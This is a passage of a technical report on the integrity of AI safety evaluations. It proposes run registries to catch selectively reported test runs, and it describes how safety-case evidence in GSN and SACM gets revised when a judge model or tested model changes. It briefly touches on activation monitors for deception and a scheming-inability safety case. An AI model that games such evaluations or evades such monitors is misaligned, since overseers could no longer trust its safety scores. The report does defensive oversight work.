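|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
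| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Registration could explain the drop because it prevents researchers from measuring many outcomes and presenting the most favorable as the main one. Kaplan and Irvin found some direct support for this. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been able to choose their primary outcome afterwards, almost half the trials might have reported a success.

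The study cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. None of the earlier trials were registered before publication and all of the later ones were, so the later period has no unregistered trials for comparison. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder to show that a new treatment has a benefit. The NHLBI had also become more involved in designing and running trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations, such as fewer comparisons with placebos, but they state that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

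The timing of registration is another weakness. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether researchers had registered a trial before publishing its results, which could be long after the trial began. Twelve of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before the 1997 law, so researchers probably registered at least some of them partway through. A researcher who registers late may already have seen some of the data.

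Registration also doesn't force anyone to publish, though a registered trial without a paper leaves an entry that outsiders can ask about. Kaplan and Irvin searched for the main paper from each of 84 large, publicly funded trials and found none for ten (12%). They do not report how many of the ten were registered, so this figure does not measure how well registration works. Large, publicly funded trials are also more likely than most to be published.

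### Preregistration for AI evaluations

An AI evaluation is much easier to repeat than a drug trial. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that extra runs are so cheap that researchers can routinely try many combinations of prompts, models, temperatures and parsers and report only one. Preregistration, which Sunkavalli used in the study of twelve judges, guards against this if the plan has a reliable date.

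*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is the most detailed scheme for AI. It divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the third phase, the evaluators submit their plan to a repository that records the date. At the end of the sixth, they add a final report that explains every departure from the plan. Either document can be private, in which case selected outsiders can compare the two.

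PREP-Eval would make it harder to change the pass limit from 15 to 20 after seeing the score, but it would not by itself reveal that a company had carried out the plan ten times. Someone could also finish a study and then "preregister" it. Carro and colleagues expect feedback on public plans to discourage this, because a reviewer might ask for a change that is impossible once the data exists. They leave running a shared repository of plans to others.

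*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way to prevent late registration. The researchers first tested 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered their datasets, settings, exclusion rules and criteria for choosing future models, and then tested six models released after that date. They could not have tried the six in advance and picked the most convenient ones. A safety team could similarly register its test before the next model finishes training.

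Some studies have adopted parts of this approach. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a content-generation system, limited the number of changes to the system and kept all failed attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, registered its plan before the paper appeared as a preprint. As with the heart trials, the registration date alone does not show that the plan came before the data.

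Few benchmarks seem to have a registered plan. According to Manifund's *PRML*, a funding page for a related project, the preregistration field in the Evaluation Cards collection was filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks. As with other empty fields there, some plans may exist but be missing from the collection. Reuel and colleagues use the field to record whether developers registered their design before building the benchmark, so even a rate of 100% would not show how often anyone had run it.

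### Registries in operation

PRML is a tool for locking a test's criteria before a run. The evaluator puts nine fields in a file, and the tool hashes the file and obtains a timestamp from an independent authority. The evaluator can also enter the hash in a transparency log. Anyone can later check that the criteria have not changed. PRML has a public registry and works with Inspect and MLflow.

According to its developer, PRML cannot yet link the locked criteria to evidence from the run that used them. An evaluator could therefore lock a limit of 20 requests, run the test ten times and report the best result. The developer also says adoption is close to zero. The project will go into maintenance mode on February 1, 2027, unless someone has started to rely on it, for example by requiring its receipts or paying to use it.

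No public registry seems to require AI companies to enter every run. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes a list, introduced in May 2026, that links to evaluation code in outside repositories, not to runs. Every Eval Ever collects only results that people choose to submit, and a developer can omit the number of attempts, which Reuel and colleagues ask for.

### A registry for the 2,000 requests

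A registry needs a rule for what counts as a run. The simplest is to require an entry for every execution that sends any test request to a model. Engineers can then debug the harness without registering each attempt by using, say, 50 practice requests that are not part of the test.

| Event | What goes into the registry |
|---|---|
| Debugging on practice requests | Nothing |
| New run on the real requests | A new entry before the first request |
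| Crash, then a restart from the same point | The same entry, with the time and cause |
| Cancelled run | The same entry, with the reason and all results so far |
| New judge on stored answers | A new entry that links to the original run |
| Retrained model | A new entry with a new hash of the weights |

Cancelled runs have to stay in the registry because an evaluator can watch the results arrive and stop a run that is going badly. The model in the example complies with about seven of the first 500 requests on average. If the evaluator sees 12, the run will probably fail, and the evaluator might be tempted to cancel it, blame the network and start again. If the registry keeps the partial labels, an auditor can check whether cancelled runs were going worse than finished ones.

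The harness should create the entry automatically and refuse to start until the registry returns a number. An entry could look like this, with invented values:

```
run_number: 7
opened: 2026-03-14T09:00:00Z
test: {name: harmful_requests, requests: (keyed hash)}
model: {weights: (hash)}
purpose: release decision
pass_rule: at most 20 of 2000 comply
closed: 2026-03-14T11:40:00Z
status: completed
provenance_record: (hash)
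```

The first six lines have to exist before the model answers anything. The harness adds the rest at the end, and the last line links to the full provenance record, which contains the score. An entry that stays open for weeks is a reason to ask what happened. Consecutive numbers make a deleted entry obvious if an outside organization issues them or regularly copies the list.

At release, the company could publish only the number of runs on each test, how many passed, and a hash of the whole registry. An auditor or regulator would see the entries and, where necessary, the records behind them. Readers would learn much more from "1.0%, the best of ten runs" than from the score alone.

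### Finding runs that nobody entered

A registry is useful only if someone can detect omissions, and the best evidence comes from organizations other than the company. For example, an outside provider may host the judge model. If ten registered runs need 2,000 judge calls each but the provider's bill lists 26,000 calls, the extra 6,000 could come from three unregistered runs. They could also come from retries or another project, so the auditor would compare the dates of the calls with those of the registered runs and ask the company about any that don't match.

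Auditors have to collect such records early, because a provider may not keep them for long, as Facchini found with OpenAI's usage history.

Bills for computing power are less helpful because they are more likely to reveal a large campaign of hidden tests than one extra run. At the GPU prices in the study by Schnabl and colleagues, generating 2,000 replies costs about 48 cents, which nobody would notice in a large AI company's accounts. Even agent tests, which can cost hundreds of dollars, are a tiny expense for such a company.

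The logs of the service that runs the model are more precise, because an auditor can search them for the text of the requests. A search for the text itself works better than a comparison of whole-prompt hashes, which would miss a run with a new prompt template. Checking only some days saves work but can easily miss a run. If a company hid runs on three days out of 90 and the auditor searched 20 random days, the chance of finding at least one would be

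1 − (70 × 69 × 68)/(90 × 89 × 88) ≈ 53%

A developer that keeps its own logs could delete the relevant parts or test a copy of the model on a separate machine. If an outside organization holds the requests and runs every test, it can count the runs itself, which avoids most of this problem. The developer could still save the requests when they first reach its servers and practice on them privately, so the outside organization needs new requests for the run that decides the release.

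Singh and colleagues found Meta's variants without Meta's help because the models were answering members of the public. Outsiders cannot observe tests run inside a company, so a registry of those tests depends much more on auditors having access.

### Objections to a compulsory registry

Large developers may run thousands of automated tests a day. Storing a register entry for each run is easy, since 10,000 one-kilobyte entries take up only ten megabytes, but nobody could read them all. Readers would mostly need the entries for tests that affect a release. All runs of a nightly bug test could share a single entry, as long as the company never uses any of their scores as evidence of safety.

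Carro and colleagues consider their protocol, PREP-Eval, a poor fit for very short deadlines, purely exploratory work and well-established routine evaluations. Writing a full plan for each routine run would be wasteful. A run registry could still cover these tests, because an automatic entry takes no extra work once someone has set up the harness.

Companies may also object that a registry would expose their plans, since a sudden series of biological tests could reveal that a new model is nearly ready. Publishing the counts only at release would avoid this, and an auditor could later use the registry's hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten the registry. The company would still have to trust the auditor with the entries.

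A more serious worry is that people will test less if every bad result goes on record. A safety team should be free to try strange prompts and look for failures. Carro and colleagues answer a similar complaint about preregistration by pointing out that preregistration still allows exploration and only shows which decisions came first. A registry could let the team mark a run as exploratory before it starts. The company could not then use that run to justify a release, however good the score. Regulators could help by treating a long list of failed tests as a sign of thorough work rather than an admission of guilt.

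Some evaluators may not need another system. The developer of PRML reports that one assurance firm made this objection because its assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing. The objection is reasonable if the firm runs every test itself and its client cannot discard an unwelcome report, but the plan doesn't help with tests the client ran before hiring the firm.

A long list of runs can make honest work look suspicious. Suppose a model complies with 60 requests, the engineers retrain it, and the new version complies with 18. The engineers have not simply rerun the same model in the hope of a better result, and the different hashes of the weights would show that the model had changed. The hashes would not show whether it had become safer in general or had only learned to refuse those 60 requests.

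A confirmation run on 2,000 new requests would help to distinguish the two and would also catch most lucky passes. The unsafe model at the start of this section had a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten independent runs, but it would have only a 6.5% chance of both doing that and then passing a single confirmation run. The registry would still have to show that only one confirmation run took place.

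## Connecting run records to the evidence in a safety case

A registry shows how many runs were done to get a score, but the people who rely on that score also need to know when the judge, the dataset or the model changes. For this, a safety case must link each claim to the record of the run that supports it. Engineers who write safety cases for vehicles and aircraft have a similar problem, because a small design change can undermine an old test. Several of their methods also suit AI evaluations.

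### How a safety case cites evidence

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents a safety argument as a diagram. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and its current definition is in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The notation has six basic elements:

| Element | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The model complies with fewer than 2% of harmful requests |
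| Strategy | How lower goals support a higher one | Argue separately about each kind of misuse |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Results of run-0314 |
| Context | Information that limits or explains a claim | The March model with its safety classifiers |
| Assumption | A statement deliberately left without support | The test requests resemble real ones |
| Justification | A reason for including a claim or choosing a strategy | Company policy sets a limit of 2% |

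Part of a safety case that uses the 2,000-request test could look like this:

```
G1: The model is safe enough for public release
  S1: Argue separately about each kind of misuse
    G2: The model complies with fewer than 2% of harmful requests
      C1: The March model with its safety classifiers
      A1: The test requests resemble real ones
      Sn1: Results of run-0314
      G3: The judge's labels are accurate enough
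        Sn2: People's labels for 200 of the replies
```

The solutions, Sn1 and Sn2, are the evidence nodes. In GSN, a solution's text only names the evidence, and the claim belongs in the goal above it. G2 can therefore lose its support even if the results of run-0314 don't change.

A context applies to the whole argument below its goal. If the company releases a different model, C1 no longer describes the released model, and everything under G2 needs to be reviewed again. One solution can also support several goals, so a single score may be evidence for claims in different parts of the case.

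Linking Sn1 to G2 asserts that the results are enough to establish the claim. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group points out that using GSN does not make an argument true.

### Where the run record attaches

A program needs more structure than a diagram provides. The *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM, 2026), from the industry standards body Object Management Group (OMG), defines a data format for safety cases and similar arguments. Version 2.3, from October 2023, is the formal version, and a beta of version 2.4 came out in September 2026.

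SACM separates the argument from the evidence. In the argument, a claim links to a reference, and the reference points to an "artifact", such as a test report. A second part of the standard describes the artifact and its history. Its classes resemble PROV's basic types:

| SACM class | What it describes | In the 2,000-request test | Nearest part of PROV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | A unit of data, with a version and date | Requests, answers, labels, score | Entity |
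| Activity | A piece of work, with start and end times | Generation, judging, aggregation | Activity |
| Participant | A person, organization or tool | The evaluator | Agent |
| Technique | The method behind an artifact | Grading with a judge model | Plan |
| Event | Something that happened to an artifact | A reviewer's correction of a label | Generation or invalidation |
| Resource | Where the artifact is | Address of the results file | Attribute |
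| Property | Any other characteristic | A content hash | Attribute |

OMG explicitly calls this provenance information. A company could copy its whole run record into these classes, but it is simpler to leave the record in its original format and describe it as one artifact:

```
artifact: provenance record of run-0314
  version: 1
  date: 2026-03-14
  resource: (address of the record)
  property: {sha256: (digest)}
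```

A program can then follow the links from G2 to Sn1, the record, and the March judge. The hash has to be a property because version 2.3 gives artifacts only a version and a date. Proposed edits in OMG's working copy of that version would add an address for the outside document and a pointer to a part of it. With such a pointer, a safety case could cite one score in a large results file.

*OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025) provides a vocabulary for expressing GSN in RDF, a general format for linked data that programs can search. PROV also has an RDF version, so a company could put its safety case and run records in one graph and search both with a single query.

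SACM also gives each claim a status, which is "asserted" by default. The status "needsSupport" means the author has yet to provide enough argument or evidence, and "defeated" means counter-evidence has overturned the claim. The distinction between these last two is useful when a dependency changes, because a mismatch alone does not show that a claim is false.

### Maintaining safety cases in other industries

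Finding everything that a change affects can be difficult. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, an early paper on the problem, warns that a minor change in an operator's role or behavior can look harmless but matter a great deal to the argument. Its effects can also spread through connections that are hard to see in a written report. *ACCESS* (2024) cites a study that found people still did most of this work by hand, sometimes with no record of which evidence belonged to which part of the system.

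Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed adding a few notes to each solution. One is the version of the evidence, and another is an input manifest, which lists everything that went into the evidence along with its version. With n inputs, the manifest is

m = {(a₁, v₁), …, (aₙ, vₙ)}

where a is an input and v its version. The notes allow three automatic checks:

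1. Find places where one safety case cites two versions of the same evidence.
2. Find evidence whose manifest lists an older version of an input than the one now in use.
3. When someone reports a change to an input, find every manifest with an old version of it.

The second check flags evidence if any input aᵢ has a current version v > vᵢ. This works for version numbers, which increase over time. Content hashes have no order, so an evaluator would check for v ≠ vᵢ instead and keep a list of the current hashes.

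If each input also has a manifest, the checks can follow indirect dependencies. Jaradat and colleagues describe life tests of a component that feed into an analysis of how it can fail, which then feeds into an analysis of the whole system. A judge, its labels and the final score form a similar chain.

Their example is a system that estimates how much fuel a heavy vehicle has left. Running out is dangerous because the engine powers the steering and brakes. The engineers had used a program to check that the software could not get stuck. Suppose they then simplify the software by merging two of its five parts. The old check's manifest lists version 1.0 of the design, so a tool could flag the check when version 1.1 appears. The researchers worked through this example on paper and left implementation and testing to future work. They acknowledge that tracking versions isn't new, since the programming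 tool "make" already does it for files.

Later work added software. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes GSN-IA, an algorithm that takes the old system, the new system and a map from system parts to the safety case, then marks which elements of the case to revise, recheck or reuse. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) presents a program that identifies evidence by hash and calculates which branch of a safety case an update affects. The paper demonstrates it on an automated valet parking system whose requirements had changed. Of these methods, the Evidential Tool Bus is the closest to a working version of what an AI evaluator would need.

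Denney, Pai and Habli's *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015) goes further by proposing that a safety case should change along with the running system. In a set of slides about the work, Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, describes a cycle of four steps: identify what the argument is unsure about, monitor data on it, analyze how the data affects confidence, and respond. The slides include two automatic rules:

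- If air traffic is denser than the argument assumes, remove the branches that rely on that assumption.
- If confidence in a claim falls below a limit, create an urgent task for an engineer to inspect its evidence.

The second rule is a better fit for changed hashes. Removing a branch because a file changed would often discard good evidence.

The 2015 paper motivated the idea with an aviation example and listed what a formal version would need, so it did not show that the approach works in practice. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) later proposed connecting safety measurements to the case through its risk model. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) tries the approach on robots that work alongside people and reports that practical uses are still scarce.

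### Proposals for AI systems

Safety cases for AI need updating more often than those for aircraft software. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of 112 studies, notes that aircraft software stays fixed after certification, while AI systems keep changing through further training, new data and new tools. It describes a system by Cârlan and colleagues (2024) that semi-automatically revises safety cases for frontier AI. The system links claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators. It was demonstrated on a safety case template for cyber risks, so the demonstration does not show how well the system works when a real product changes often.

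Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, gives more detailed rules. Each piece of evidence has a list of the parts it depends on, and the list states how important each part is. The effect of a change depends on this importance and on the size of the change:

| Importance of the part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
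| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" cannot support new decisions until someone repeats the test, although it can support an existing approval until a deadline. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supports becomes "Unresolved".

Srivastava demonstrates the rules on an invented customer service agent that can issue refunds. A major update to the agent's model invalidates one of four pieces of evidence, which leaves one claim unresolved and does not affect the others. A script reproduces the example's calculations, but nobody has tested whether the method leads to better decisions. The table's entries are only suggested defaults.

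### From a new judge to a revised claim

These ideas can be combined into a procedure for AI evaluations:

1. Compare each identifier in the run record with the current one.
2. Mark any evidence with a mismatch.
3. Follow the links upward and mark every claim that relies on that evidence.
4. Classify the change by which stage of the run it could affect.
5. Rescore the stored answers, rerun the model, or write down why neither is necessary.
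6. Update the status of the marked claims, and keep the old evidence.

In March, the judge labels 20 of the 2,000 replies as compliance, a rate of 1.0%. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 0.65% to 1.54%. The Wilson method works better for rates near zero than the simpler formula with s/√N. G2 claims a rate below 2% for requests of this kind, not only the 2,000 in the test, so the interval matters as well as the score. Srivastava counts such a claim as supported only if the upper end of the interval is no higher than a limit the company set before the test. The March result passes because 1.54% is below 2%.

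In September, the company replaces the March judge with a newer model. A program compares the record with the current setup:

| Dependency | March record | September setup | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | (hash A) | (hash A) | Yes |
| Tested model and system prompt | model-1, (hash B) | model-1, (hash B) | Yes |
| Judge | judge-march | judge-september | No |
| Grading prompt | (hash C) | (hash C) | Yes |
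| Analysis script | commit 9c41e07 | commit 2f80b1d | No |

Both mismatches lead to Sn1. The two versions of the analysis script differ only in a corrected comment, so the evaluator notes this and moves on. The new judge requires only rescoring.

The program also has to mark Sn2, the check in which people labeled 200 replies, because that check supported only the accuracy of the March judge. The evaluator can still compare the people's labels with the new judge's labels for the same replies.

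The new judge labels 46 of the stored answers as compliance. The rate is now 2.3%, with an interval of about 1.73% to 3.05%. Suppose the labels break down like this:

| | New judge: complied | New judge: refused |
|---|---|---|
| **March judge: complied** | 18 | 2 |
| **March judge: refused** | 28 | 1,952 |

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, suggests measuring such differences item by item. Its drift statistic is the probability that two versions give different outcomes for the same request:

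D = P(g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x))

Here x is a request, and g₁ and g₂ are the outcomes from the two versions. For the judges' labels, D is 30/2,000, or 1.5%. *RADE* points out that a value above zero shows which items to inspect and is not in itself a failure. The evaluator therefore has 30 replies to read.

The two judges clearly differ in strictness. If each of the 30 disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 2 would happen less than one time in a million. But the split does not show which judge is right. People should read the disputed replies without knowing which judge gave which label, because someone who wants to save the claim may otherwise favor the March judge.

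With 2,000 requests, the upper end of the interval stays below 2% only if no more than 27 replies comply. If reviewers agree with both judges on the 18 shared cases and with the new judge on the other two, they would have to overturn at least 19 of the new judge's 28 additional labels to restore the claim.

The disputed replies do not reveal mistakes that both judges made. Reviewers could check a random sample of the 1,952 replies that both judges called refusals, but a small sample gives little evidence about rare errors. If 27 of those replies were really compliance, a sample of 200 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. Sn2 has the same weakness because it uses only 200 labels to support a claim about a rate below 2%.

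If the reviewers mostly agree with the new judge, G2 becomes "needsSupport". "Defeated" would be too strong, because the new interval still includes rates below 2%. The company keeps Sn1 in the safety case, marks it as superseded and adds the new result next to it.

The link upward leads to G1, the claim that the model is safe enough for release. G1 may still be true, but the argument no longer establishes it. The company could improve the safeguards and rerun the test. It could also weaken G2 to "fewer than 3.5%", but it would be choosing that limit after seeing the result. The weaker claim helps only if the rest of the argument works with 3.5%, for example because the original risk analysis allowed for that rate.

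If the true rate is 2.3%, a much larger test would narrow the interval around a number above the limit, so it would not support the original claim.

### Three triggers and their queries

The example began with an updated dependency. A newly discovered defect or a change to the tested model can also cast doubt on a claim, but each calls for a different query:

```
updated dependency:
  find evidence where recorded(d) != current(d), for any dependency d

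defect in an old dependency:
  find evidence where recorded(judge) = judge-march

changed model:
  find evidence for claims about the released system
  where recorded(model) != released(model)
```

An old result can still be correct after one of its dependencies is updated. If the March judge was accurate, its labels are still accurate after the company stops using it. The update mainly gives the company a reason and an opportunity to check the old result. Rescoring also keeps later results comparable, since the new judge will score the next model.

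A defect can make a result wrong even when nothing has changed. Suppose the company still uses the March judge in June and finds that it mistakes some compliant replies for refusals. The first query returns nothing because the recorded and current identifiers match. A forward query from the faulty judge finds the results that depend on it, including those for older models that customers still use. This works only if whoever reports the defect names the judge's exact version.

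A defect in the judge also calls for a faster response than an update does, because the company already has a specific reason to doubt the result. After an update, it can usually keep relying on the old result while it rescores the answers.

**If the model changes**, the old evidence is still correct, but it describes a different system from the one in the claim. Every test of the old model is affected, because none of them match the context, C1. Rescoring doesn't help, because the stored answers came from the old model. This query should also cover the safety classifiers and system prompt, since users receive the whole system's replies.

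Some changes to a model probably matter less than others. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested small classifiers that detect signs of harmful requests or deception in a model's internal activity. The researchers trained the classifiers on two original models and applied them to updated versions. Quantization, which compresses the weights, barely affected the classifiers, but further training often made them worse.

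This is a reason to check more carefully after further training, but not a reason to skip the test after compression. The study measured the classifiers, not how often the models complied with harmful requests.

A few general benchmarks cannot replace the rerun either. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026), an exploratory study comparing several versions of language models, found that tests aimed at specific risks could reveal regressions that overall scores missed. The company could first send the new model a sample of the 2,000 requests and stop if the model does badly, but the company needs the full test to support the same claim.

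The drift statistic from *RADE* can show which requests the old and new models handle differently. It does not detect a change in content when the outcome stays the same. If the old model gave vague harmful advice and the new one gives precise instructions, both are recorded as "complied", so the company also has to read some of the replies.

### Undeclared dependencies

The procedure cannot detect a change in a dependency that nobody recorded, such as a content filter on the judge's endpoint. Srivastava treats a record with no declared dependencies as a defect and requires a retest after any change larger than a patch. A record that lists nine of ten dependencies is harder to catch because it looks complete.

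As a safeguard, Srivastava's records have a review date and, optionally, an expiry date, after which the evidence can no longer support a claim. The company therefore looks at the evidence again even if no alarm has gone off. Regularly rescoring stored answers, as in the earlier "judge-latest" example, also helps.

Even a perfect record of the run does not cover changes in the outside world. If attackers invent a new kind of jailbreak in June, the requests, model and judge all still match the March record. The score is still correct for those 2,000 requests, but the assumption that they resemble real ones is now doubtful. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) therefore lists new information about threats among the reasons to reassess a safety case, along with model updates and wider deployment. Someone has to monitor for new threats because they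 don't change any of the hashes in the run record.

### Alarms from harmless commits

If the harness's maintainers make five commits a week, they will make about 130 between March and September, most of them unrelated to the test. If each commit raised an alarm, people would learn to ignore the alarms, much as with Inspect's dirty flag.

An evaluator can dismiss many of these changes without calling a model:

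- If only the scoring code has changed, run it on the judge's stored text and compare the 2,000 labels. If they are identical, the change did not affect this result.
- If the code that builds prompts has changed, build all 2,000 prompts again and compare their hashes with the old ones.
- If a commit touches only documentation, ignore it.

The second check does not catch every change to the generation stage. A commit that lowers the output limit or adds a retry can alter the answers without changing the prompts. A person should review such changes or rerun part of the test.

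The amount of checking can also depend on the claim. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a framework for autonomous systems in which tools automatically regenerate evidence that is easy to produce, while people handle complex or high-impact claims. For the 2,000 requests, a program could rescore the answers after every judge update, and a person could decide what a changed score means for the release.

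### Scores without a link to their run

If a safety case contains only the sentence "The model complied with 1.0% of harmful requests", a program cannot connect that sentence to any run record. Even if the March run has an excellent record, a query that starts from the faulty judge will find the score in that record but not the safety case. METR's outdated FAQ answer about GPT-5 had the same problem.

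The link has to exist in both directions to be useful. Sn1 should contain the run's ID and the hash of its record, so that a reader can find the run. The company also needs an index of the claims that cite each run. A program can build the index from the safety case, as long as every solution uses the same ID format. The program can then also run the first check from Jaradat and colleagues, and point out the conflict if one chapter cites the March score and another cites the September score.

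If the evaluator that produced a published score cannot supply a run record, the company can either repeat the test itself or list the score as evidence with unknown dependencies and a short expiry date.

### Small changes that add up

Several changes can each be too small to matter but together overturn a claim. Suppose a company ignores any change that moves the score by less than 0.2 percentage points, and three changes happen over the summer:

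| Setup | Replies labeled as compliance | Score | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 20 | 1.00% | 1.54% |
| New judge snapshot | 23 | 1.15% | 1.72% |
| Reworded grading prompt | 26 | 1.30% | 1.90% |
| Corrected parser | 29 | 1.45% | 2.07% |

Each step adds only 0.15 points, so the company ignores all three. After the third, the upper end of the interval is above 2% and the claim no longer has enough support. If the company had compared each new score with the original instead of the previous one, it would have seen a difference of 0.30 points after the second change, in time for a review.

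This works only if someone measures the effect of each change. If the company calls the changes "patches" and never rescores the answers, it has no numbers to add. Srivastava's impact table does not account for how changes accumulate, and the paper advises organizations to set their own limit. A simple limit is to rescore everything after every fifth unmeasured change, or after three months if that comes sooner.

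### Who decides which changes matter

A "material" change is one that requires the company to reconsider a claim, but companies often leave the term vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying it may update its safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The reviewers ask for more detail on what would make an update necessary. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also calls for defined triggers, because without them even a well-built case "degrades silently".

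The developer is the obvious candidate to write the rule because it knows which parts of the system affect the test, but it also has the most to lose from a strict rule. A developer whose score has just risen from 1.0% to 2.3% may sincerely believe that the new judge is too harsh, so the rule should be written before the result is known.

An outside auditor has less reason than the developer to explain away a bad result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes certificates that stay valid only while the developer keeps the record of their underlying assumptions current. After a material change, the auditor flags or downgrades the certificate until a review is complete. This gives the developer a reason to resolve quickly whether the certificate still holds, but the auditor still depends on the developer to report changes that outsiders cannot see. A regulator could require developers to have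 a rule and to report when it applies, but would struggle to set one number for every test.

One workable division is for the developer to propose the rule and an independent auditor to approve it before the first run. Srivastava asks for a similar separation when the possible harm is severe: someone other than the evaluation team and the product's owners must approve the decision. The software only reports that a decision is needed.

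The rule itself should depend on how close the claim is to failing. Under the 2% limit, a result of 20 compliant replies has room for seven more, while a result of two has room for 25. A judge update that adds ten would overturn the first claim and leave the second standing. For G2, the company and the auditor could agree on these terms:

- Any change to the model, its system prompt or its safety classifiers requires a rerun.
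- Any change to the judge or the grading prompt requires rescoring.
- More than 27 compliant replies suspends the claim, whatever the reason for the increase.
- The auditor has to approve any exception.

If they grant an exception, they can add it to the safety case as a GSN justification, with the date and the approvers' names. A later reviewer can then find the decision and challenge it.
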